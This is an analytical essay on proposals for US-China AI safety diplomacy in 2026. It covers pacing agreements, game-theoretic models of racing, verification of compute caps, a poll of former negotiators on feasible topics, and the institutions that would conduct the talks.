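1. an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns;
2. a definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require both countries to pace development in future;
3. a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting;
4. a joint declaration that research on alignment and control should be public;
5. a statement by the two presidents on the risk of losing control.

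None of these is a limit on AI development. The second comes closest, because it would settle when limits should begin, but not what they would be. Its wording came from a post by China's state broadcaster, CCTV, which wanted the talks to separate genuine security threats from "merely technological competition". That Chinese origin makes it a promising place to start, but the distinction is hard to draw, because a model that writes excellent code is a commercial product and may also be very good at breaking into networks.

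In its post, CCTV also demanded that the United States first show that any rules would bind American companies. Conner and colleagues thought the United States had already mostly met this condition, which seems generous. They cited investigations of OpenAI by state attorneys general and an Illinois law that requires outside audits, but those audits begin only in 2028. The federal government's arrangements for reviewing new models were secret, so Chinese officials could not judge them.

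The fourth proposal has a different difficulty, because some safety research also makes models more capable. RAND's 2025 commentary was more cautious about it than the Center for this reason. The Center argued that better control techniques give no country a lasting advantage, and that Americans might benefit from publishing their techniques even if China published nothing, since Chinese developers could build them into open models used worldwide.

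Kelly and colleagues noted that the summit that month ended without a formal AI agreement. The governments did agree on an incident channel and another round of talks, which covers the Center's first proposal and a small part of its third. As of 5 December, neither government had announced a definition of a genuine threat or a working group on pacing.

Bessent had dismissed a pause on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Conner and colleagues saw some hope in this, since Chinese agreement would remove that objection. But Bessent may have had other objections, and someone would still have to ask China whether it would agree to a pause.

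### McGuire's plan for a wider lead first

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, also wants an agreement that constrains AI. Before the Beijing summit, he wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Trump should not seek an AI safety agreement there, and should instead create the conditions for one "down the road". MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, presented such an agreement as McGuire's goal for the dialogue itself, but they joined phrases from separate passages of his article.

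McGuire thought an agreement in 2026 would fail. By McGuire's estimate, China was about eight months behind. Its leaders believed they could catch up, so they would refuse any constraint that prevented that. Even if they signed, the United States could not verify whether they complied, and McGuire considered China's record on arms control poor.

That left three ways to change Beijing's mind. Washington could loosen export controls, let China catch up, and hope for good behaviour. It could wait for a disaster to prompt cooperation, as the Cuban Missile Crisis led the United States and the Soviet Union to agree on a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban within nine months. Or it could tighten export controls and widen its lead to 18 or 24 months. McGuire chose the third option, combined with a narrow safety dialogue that would not discuss the controls.

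The reasoning is that if China were far behind, it would fear American AI enough to want limits on it, even modest ones. China would also be more likely to comply, because the United States could use its better models to detect cheating.

An American government that had just gained a two-year lead would have little reason to accept limits on its own companies, and McGuire conceded that China would have little leverage to demand them. Tighter controls would also need time to take full effect, and the Center for American Progress was worried about what AI might do in the meantime. Chinese officials who already suspected that safety talks were a way to hold China back would find their suspicion confirmed.

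*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, October 2026) also proposes using pressure, but to reach a different bargain, a deal on the pace of AI development. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for slower development by then. The paper argues that China would never accept a pacing deal that left it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual one.

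### The case for modest aims

MacCarthy and Schonander thought even defining red lines was too much for the next phase of talks. They were disagreeing with Paul Triolo, an industry analyst who hoped the dialogue could set red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation. If the two countries negotiate, each may treat a precaution as a concession and delay it until the other offers something in return, whereas exchanging methods involves no such bargaining.

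Carnegie's Matt Sheehan reached a similar position with the proposal for safety work in parallel. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) wrote in September that the two countries weren't ready to slow down but still had plenty to talk about, which does not rule out limits later. The same week, Carnegie's Leicht and Singer (2026) took up the harder question in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, starting from the problem that AI is moving faster than most institutions, including governments, can manage.

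Much of the dispute is about timing, as the table shows.

| Author | What to do now | When limits would come |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2025 paper on incentives | Start diplomacy to reduce the risk of war | Possibly later, as part of wider cooperation |
| RAND, 2026 paper on contingencies | Plan, so that future cooperation stays possible | Only if the United States later chooses to engage |
| Center for American Progress | Discuss pacing and define what would trigger it | When both countries see a genuine threat |
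| McGuire | Hold narrow talks and tighten export controls | After the American lead has grown |
| Goldstein and Salib | Seek a mutual pacing deal, with throttling as a threat | As soon as China agrees |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Exchange methods without negotiating | Perhaps after trust has grown, starting with red lines and limits on release |
| Sheehan | Improve safety in parallel | A bonus if it happens, but doubtful during intense competition |

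The Center for American Progress and Brookings papers both propose starting with non-binding talks, but they differ over whether to mention pacing at the first meeting. Mentioning it could make Chinese officials suspicious of the whole dialogue, including the exchange of testing methods. If the governments leave it out and a model suddenly proves much more dangerous than expected, they will have discussed nothing relevant. A separate working group on pacing would reduce the first risk because it could fail without ending the rest of the dialogue.

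### Would holding back be rational?

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each country. RAND's modelling shows why that conclusion depends on how dangerous leaders think the race is.

Suppose each country must either race or hold back. The invented scores below show how one country might value each outcome. Only their order matters.

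| Outcome for this country | Racing creates no shared danger | Racing could cause a disaster for both |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| It races and the rival holds back | 8 | 4 |
| Both race | 4 | −1 |
| It holds back and the rival races | 2 | −2 |

With no shared danger, racing is better whatever the rival does. A country that races scores 8 instead of 6 if its rival holds back, and 4 instead of 2 if its rival races. Both countries therefore race and score 4, although each would have scored 6 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a game of this type, in which cooperation produces the most economic growth but the countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding wonder weapons or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike made matters worse, as did letting the countries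 play repeatedly, although repetition often makes cooperation easier.

Once the shared danger is counted, a country does better to hold back if its rival does (a payoff of 6 rather than 4), but it still does better to race if its rival races (−1 rather than −2). Two outcomes are therefore stable, both countries holding back or both racing, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. The RAND paper similarly found that shared risks could open a way to cooperation.

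Martin and Kelly's conclusion therefore holds if leaders in both countries believe the danger is large and shared, and each side is confident that the other will hold back. If either government thinks the danger is remote, it is playing the first game. A separate RAND model, which weighs the benefits of reaching AGI first against the risks of AGI, suggests that incentives will keep favouring faster development until the countries have some way to coordinate.

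### How a limit could keep a country behind

Beijing has a historical reason to be wary. McGuire's example of restraint after a crisis was the partial test ban of 1963, which the Chinese government denounced as a fraud that protected the existing nuclear powers. China tested its first nuclear weapon the following year. McGuire reported that leading Chinese military strategists still describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they believe concessions in such talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

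Whether an AI limit would hold China back depends on its design:

- *An equal slowdown* keeps the order of the race. If China is eight months behind and both countries halve their speed, it will need sixteen months to reach the point where the United States is today.
- *A freeze on computing power* would be worse for China. By McGuire's estimate, China would produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms. A freeze would make much of that gap permanent.
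- *A fixed ceiling on ability* would favour China, because American companies would have to stop at the ceiling while Chinese companies kept climbing towards it. American officials would probably object.
- *A ban on recursive self-improvement* would bind whichever country was closest to it first. The other might still suspect that the leader had already gained what it needed.

A ceiling is thus the easiest limit for a country in second place to accept, and the one that most clearly requires the leader to give up its lead. An agreement might combine it with something the Americans want, such as protection against the theft of their models. But negotiators would then be trading concessions, which Sheehan and the Brookings authors hoped to avoid.

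### What inspectors would have to check

A government that accepts a limit needs to know that its rival is keeping to it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes caps on training computation, which can be measured, as its main example. Ideally, countries might instead require international approval of a safety case, a reasoned argument that a particular system is safe, but the science of AI safety is still too undeveloped for that.

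Suppose the two countries require permission for any training run of more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. A modern AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it runs at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days, it completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations. A company would need some 290,000 chips to reach the limit in that time. A site of that size would draw several hundred megawatts of electricity, so it would be hard to hide.

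The company could, however, spread the work over ten smaller sites or take a year instead of 100 days. Inspectors would therefore have to know where the chips were, what each large group of them had been used for, and how much computation went into any one model. They would also need to tell training apart from answering users' questions. As developers learn to train more efficiently, a run below the cap could produce a model that once required a run above it, so the governments would have to keep lowering the cap and would argue about it each time.

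It is especially hard to prove that something did not happen. A developer can use its records to show how it trained a model, but not to prove that it has no secret data centre elsewhere. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, identifies this uneven burden of proof as a challenge, along with a trade-off between transparency and security, since inspectors may take secrets back with them.

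Technical tools could ease that trade-off. Security features inside a chip, or separate devices attached to it, could record what kind of work the chip did without revealing the model. Inspectors and protected whistleblowers could provide a check that doesn't rely on hardware. Using several independent methods would make cheating harder, because a violator would have to evade all of them. But Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect a monitoring feature in an American-designed chip, and Americans would be just as suspicious of a Chinese one.

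Engineers also need to know what to verify. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives two examples of claims a developer might have to prove: that the model running on certain computers is one that passed agreed tests, and that training is following agreed code and data. Different claims need different tools, such as network cable taps, power monitors, or a way to prove that a computer's memory has been wiped. Amodo builds such tools and so benefits from demand for them, but its request for governments and companies to say which claims matter most is reasonable, and officials can answer it without agreeing to any limit.

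Chinese researchers now take part in some of this preparation. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, is by researchers from Chinese and Western institutions, including Lu Chuanying, who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, and Saad Siddiqui, who led the Oxford comparison of policy documents. The researchers divide verification into three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They also discuss how the two countries could develop the tools in ways that both trust, and say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing.

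McGuire was probably right that neither country could have verified a broad limit in 2026. But *Verification for International AI Governance* also finds that near-term research and policy changes could make later agreements cheaper to verify and less likely to expose secrets. It stresses that mobile devices in sensitive fields, such as AI-enabled weapons, are an exception, because detailed regulation there faces severe political obstacles. Large data centres do not move, and their owners can admit inspectors without revealing where military forces are.

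## Which topics do experienced negotiators expect to work?

Former American officials who have negotiated with China expect official talks on most AI safety topics to achieve little. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat and a fellow at the research group GovAI, asked seven of them to rate twelve topics for ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, published shortly before the September 2026 summit. They gave better than even odds to only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software (code that anyone can read and reuse).

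### The poll

Kimmel also polled six people who work on AI safety or take part in unofficial (Track II) dialogues. Everyone scored each topic from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value, meaning how much the topic matters for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Some topics came from the Oxford study of policy documents, and others from news coverage of the dialogue the two governments announced in May.

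Kimmel's discussion of the results singles out five topics. The other seven met neither of the standards in the table.

| Topic | Former officials put feasibility above 50% | Among the leaders on feasibility and value combined |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear risk | Yes | Yes |
| Using new models to fix flaws in open-source software | Yes | No |
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats that AI models could make possible | No | Yes |
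| Biosecurity controls on models | No | Yes |
| Risks from non-state actors | No | Yes |

Kimmel recommended starting with weapons threats like those in the third row. A working group would first share information that each side would lose little by sharing, then move on to closer technical and political cooperation. But the former officials did not think such talks were more likely to succeed than fail, so the recommendation makes sense only if the value of success counts for a lot. That is defensible, because a modest chance of preventing a man-made epidemic may be worth more than a good chance of repairing some software.

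The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent. Its members may have had better experiences. Kimmel cites a count of twelve unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West, and participants in such meetings don't have to get two governments to approve a text. Brookings says the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has explored subjects before either government had fully worked out its position.

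Some people in AI safety also have much larger ambitions. Kimmel's example is "Plan A", a scenario in which the two countries declare their computing power and agree to pause AI training by 2029. Kimmel thought Beijing might see such an offer as a covert attempt to contain China. China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind, and Kimmel considered this a better guide to its behaviour on AI than past arms control treaties.

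### What thirteen people can show

In a group of seven, changing one person's score by one point moves the average by about 0.14. Kimmel wrote that the two successful topics "eked out" their place above 50 per cent, so the list might have changed if one or two people had scored differently.

It is also unclear how a score from 1 to 5 becomes a percentage. If 1 means no chance and 5 means certainty, then 50 per cent is a score of 3, and the seven officials' scores must total at least 22 to exceed it. If the percentage is the score divided by 5, then 50 per cent is a score of 2.5, and a total of 18 is enough. A total of 19 would be 43 per cent by the first method and 54 per cent by the second. Someone who circles a 3 may also mean only "so-so", rather than any particular probability.

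Suppose the officials' scores on a topic typically differed from their average by about one point. Even if Kimmel had picked the seven at random from all former officials with this experience, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 0.9 points either way, on a scale only four points long. If the seven averaged 3.2, the average for the whole group could then be anywhere from 2.3 to 4.1.

Kimmel chose the officials from professional contacts and found the Track II group through contacts and referrals, so neither group was a random sample. People who know one another from the same negotiations may well have drawn the same lessons from them. The difference between the groups held for nearly every topic, which makes it look more reliable, but the same six people scored all twelve topics, so a single optimist among them would have raised every average.

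No Chinese officials took part in the poll, although feasibility depends on what Beijing would accept. AI Safety in China said China's policy community appeared open to talks on the risks of advanced AI, and noted that Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, had urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at a conference in Munich in February. Such speeches don't show which of the twelve topics a Chinese official could get permission to discuss. The poll is best read as a set of short interviews with well-informed Americans and their acquaintances, so the reasons respondents gave matter more than the averages.

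### What the former officials had seen fail

Many of those reasons come from the dialogues themselves. After Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled or suspended eight kinds of contact in one day. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists them:

- *Cancelled:* talks between theatre commanders, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, and meetings on military safety at sea.
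- *Suspended:* cooperation on returning illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime and illegal drugs, and talks on climate change.

Half of these concerned crime or illegal migration. Both countries want fewer drug traffickers, just as both want to keep AI away from terrorists, but that shared interest did not protect the cooperation. It may even have made suspending the cooperation a more useful punishment, because Washington would miss it. Talks on AI misuse by non-state actors could be suspended in the same way after the next dispute over Taiwan.

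Agreements can also remain in force but go unused, as when Chinese officials declined an American call about the balloon in 2023. Some promises are impossible to enforce, and Kimmel gives the example of the agreement on commercial hacking that Barack Obama and Xi reached in September 2015. According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015), neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". They also planned a hotline and a twice-yearly high-level dialogue on cybercrime, which is much of what people now propose for AI.

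Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues (2015) wrote in *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, a briefing for the US Congress, that with the agreement China seemed for the first time to accept the American distinction between spying for national security and spying for profit. They also reported doubts about whether the deal reflected the Chinese military's intentions. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that, a year later, the two countries had held two rounds of talks and a senior US justice official had confirmed that Chinese attacks were fewer but more focused.

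The agreement may not have caused that fall. The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h* (2018), which summarises a review by Australian, American and German researchers, attributed it to changes inside China. Xi's anti-corruption campaign had caught military hackers who stole for private gain after work, and a reorganisation had refocused the military's cyber forces on military goals. Units connected with the Ministry of State Security then took over the commercial spying, reportedly with more skill. In December 2018 the US government charged two hackers with working in association with that ministry. Rosenstein said that the alleged activity violated the 2015 commitment (*Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*).

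The weak point was the word "intent". A government that steals an aircraft design can say it wanted to study a rival's air force, even if a state-owned manufacturer later uses the design. Kimmel noted that neither country trusts the other to judge its motives, and CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) found that ambiguities in the promise had made it unclear what counted as compliance.

Promises about AI can easily have the same flaw. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026) quotes the Chinese account of the September summit, which says the two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". Officials would first have to agree on what counts as misuse, and a government accused of it could again claim good intentions.

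The 2015 agreement still had some value. Within two months China had made a similar deal with Britain, and the G20 countries had accepted the same norm. The Strategist also argued that Obama got the agreement by building pressure, with criminal charges in 2014 and a legal basis for sanctions in April 2015. If so, part of the problem was that the pressure did not last.

### Why nuclear risk and software repair?

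Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which gave the two governments something to build on. That promise can't be verified either, but a government has little to gain by secretly breaking it, while it can gain a lot by secretly stealing trade secrets. Former officials who had watched the cyber agreement fail may have preferred a promise that each government has its own reasons to keep.

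Others share their view. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that AI agreements may have more potential in the nuclear domain than in other areas. In November the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI-Led Delegation Advances U.S.-China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue in Beijing* described a meeting at which former senior US officials discussed accidental, mistaken and unauthorised nuclear use with Chinese counterparts. Lonergan pointed out that a 2021 Chinese government paper had already warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation.

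The topic has to stay narrow. A discussion of whether AI may take part in a launch decision could succeed, but one about the number of missiles would probably stall. Perry World House noted that the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, and that American concern about China's nuclear build-up was one obstacle to extending it.

Events since the poll fit the officials' forecast fairly well. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the AI rivalry would not affect the presidents' understanding on human involvement in military decisions, AsiaOne reported. But the former officials may have rated the topic highly because they already knew leaders could agree on such a statement.

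Software repair is a less obvious choice. Companies in both countries rely on much of the same open-source code, and a published fix protects all of them. As with incident warnings, the difficulty is handling a flaw before everyone has fixed it. Kimmel thought a statement of principles might help, but the work itself would require close cooperation. The former officials may therefore have been scoring something fairly modest, such as a joint declaration that AI companies should report the flaws their models find.

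### Who would run the talks?

The poll asked about topics, but talks also need people who can discuss a topic and carry out what they agree. In both governments, different people hold the technical knowledge and the political power, which Asia Society called an "expertise-authority gap" in its June 2026 analysis. The table summarizes its account of the most likely participants.

| Body | What it could contribute | What limits it |
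|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The US government's largest pool of expertise in testing models | It cannot regulate, and companies cooperate voluntarily |
| US National Security Agency | AI expertise and political weight | As an intelligence agency, it is an awkward participant in early talks |
| US Department of Energy and its nuclear security agency | Classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since 2024 | These tests cover only part of the agenda |
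| US Treasury | Bessent's closeness to Trump and his lead role in trade talks | A small staff and little background in AI |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | A registration system for generative AI services, with security assessments | It has close ties to the Communist Party's propaganda and information-control system |
| Chinese foreign ministry | Diplomats who represent China in international AI talks | It lacks technical capacity and the rank to direct other ministries |
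| Chinese commerce ministry | Control over exports and other trade measures | Higher-ranking bodies can take over sensitive cases |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Links to leading research institutes, some of which test models | It is a network, not a government agency, and does no testing itself |

Asia Society thought chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks might be the easiest subject for early technical exchange, which agrees with Kimmel's recommendation. Cyber topics were more sensitive because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure and the copying of American models. This sensitivity is a reason to doubt the former officials' optimism about software repair.

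Even on weapons risks, the two delegations might not include comparable experts. The American one could include people who have tested models for nuclear risks in classified settings. Chinese technical institutes do not appear to have similar relationships with their country's security agencies, so it isn't obvious whom Beijing would send to talk to the American testers.

The American side has been unstable too. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, after four days because Burns had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its model evaluations. A Chinese expert could prepare for months to meet the centre's staff and then find that they had lost their authority or their jobs.

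The Chinese officials who negotiate may not be the ones who decide. Asia Society pointed to Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who helps oversee the cyberspace regulator and can quickly bring its warnings about AI to the top leadership. Cai and others like him may rarely meet American negotiators, who would then have to persuade them through a report from a foreign or commerce ministry official with little power over the security services.

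Analysts disagree about what went wrong in the 2024 Geneva talks. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), like Knight and Singer, blamed the mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese diplomats. Asia Society mostly blamed the use of generalist diplomats and White House staff. Both accounts could be true if experts attended but generalists were in charge. In that case, adding scientists to the delegations would help only if someone with power had to act on their advice.

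Kimmel proposed gathering outside knowledge before the talks begin. After the May summit, Washington asked the public to comment on planned tariff changes. It could do the same for AI and ask companies and researchers which safety efforts would suffer without Beijing's involvement, and which warning signs they see in the latest open-weight models.

### The case that talks favour Beijing

Some American policymakers regard China itself as the main AI risk and doubt that the talks are worth having. In Kimmel's summary of their case, Chinese negotiators have reason to concede very little, and long talks prolong a status quo that often suits Beijing. In their view, the talks also let China look like a responsible power while it puts off binding rules. These critics also point to China's slow and inadequate enforcement of earlier promises on hacking and trade.

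The scepticism crosses party lines. Semafor reported that Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. James Lankford, a Republican, supported the dialogue. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, wanted the September summit to secure Chinese action on earlier commitments and avoid strategic concessions, though it did not argue against AI talks in particular.

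Kimmel called several of these objections fair but did not think they ruled out cooperation. Kimmel argued that export controls already have a place in economic talks and should stay there. Since the countries will never agree on censorship, the United States should develop countermeasures at home and promote its own AI abroad. The two countries can still work together to reduce dangers to both. This reply answers the objections about the choice of topics, but it does not fully answer the complaint about delay, since a government can also stall on a subject of common interest.

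Whether delay helps Beijing depends on what Washington gives up while it waits. By most estimates the United States has the stronger models, so talks that change nothing would leave it ahead. Talks would hurt the United States if its officials postponed chip controls or other measures to keep the atmosphere pleasant, but there is no obvious sign that they have. The restrictions the Commerce Department announced in the week of the Shenzhen summit covered even chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

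Some former officials valued talks for what they reveal about Chinese AI, even without an agreement. One of them, Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, spoke of learning China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them, according to Chow.

Kimmel set a low minimum for the September summit: the presidents should affirm that catastrophic AI risks require talks, and preferably show that their staff had followed up on the May announcement. The presidents roughly met this minimum, but by 5 December neither government had published an account of the session promised for November. That outcome is close to what the sceptics would have predicted.
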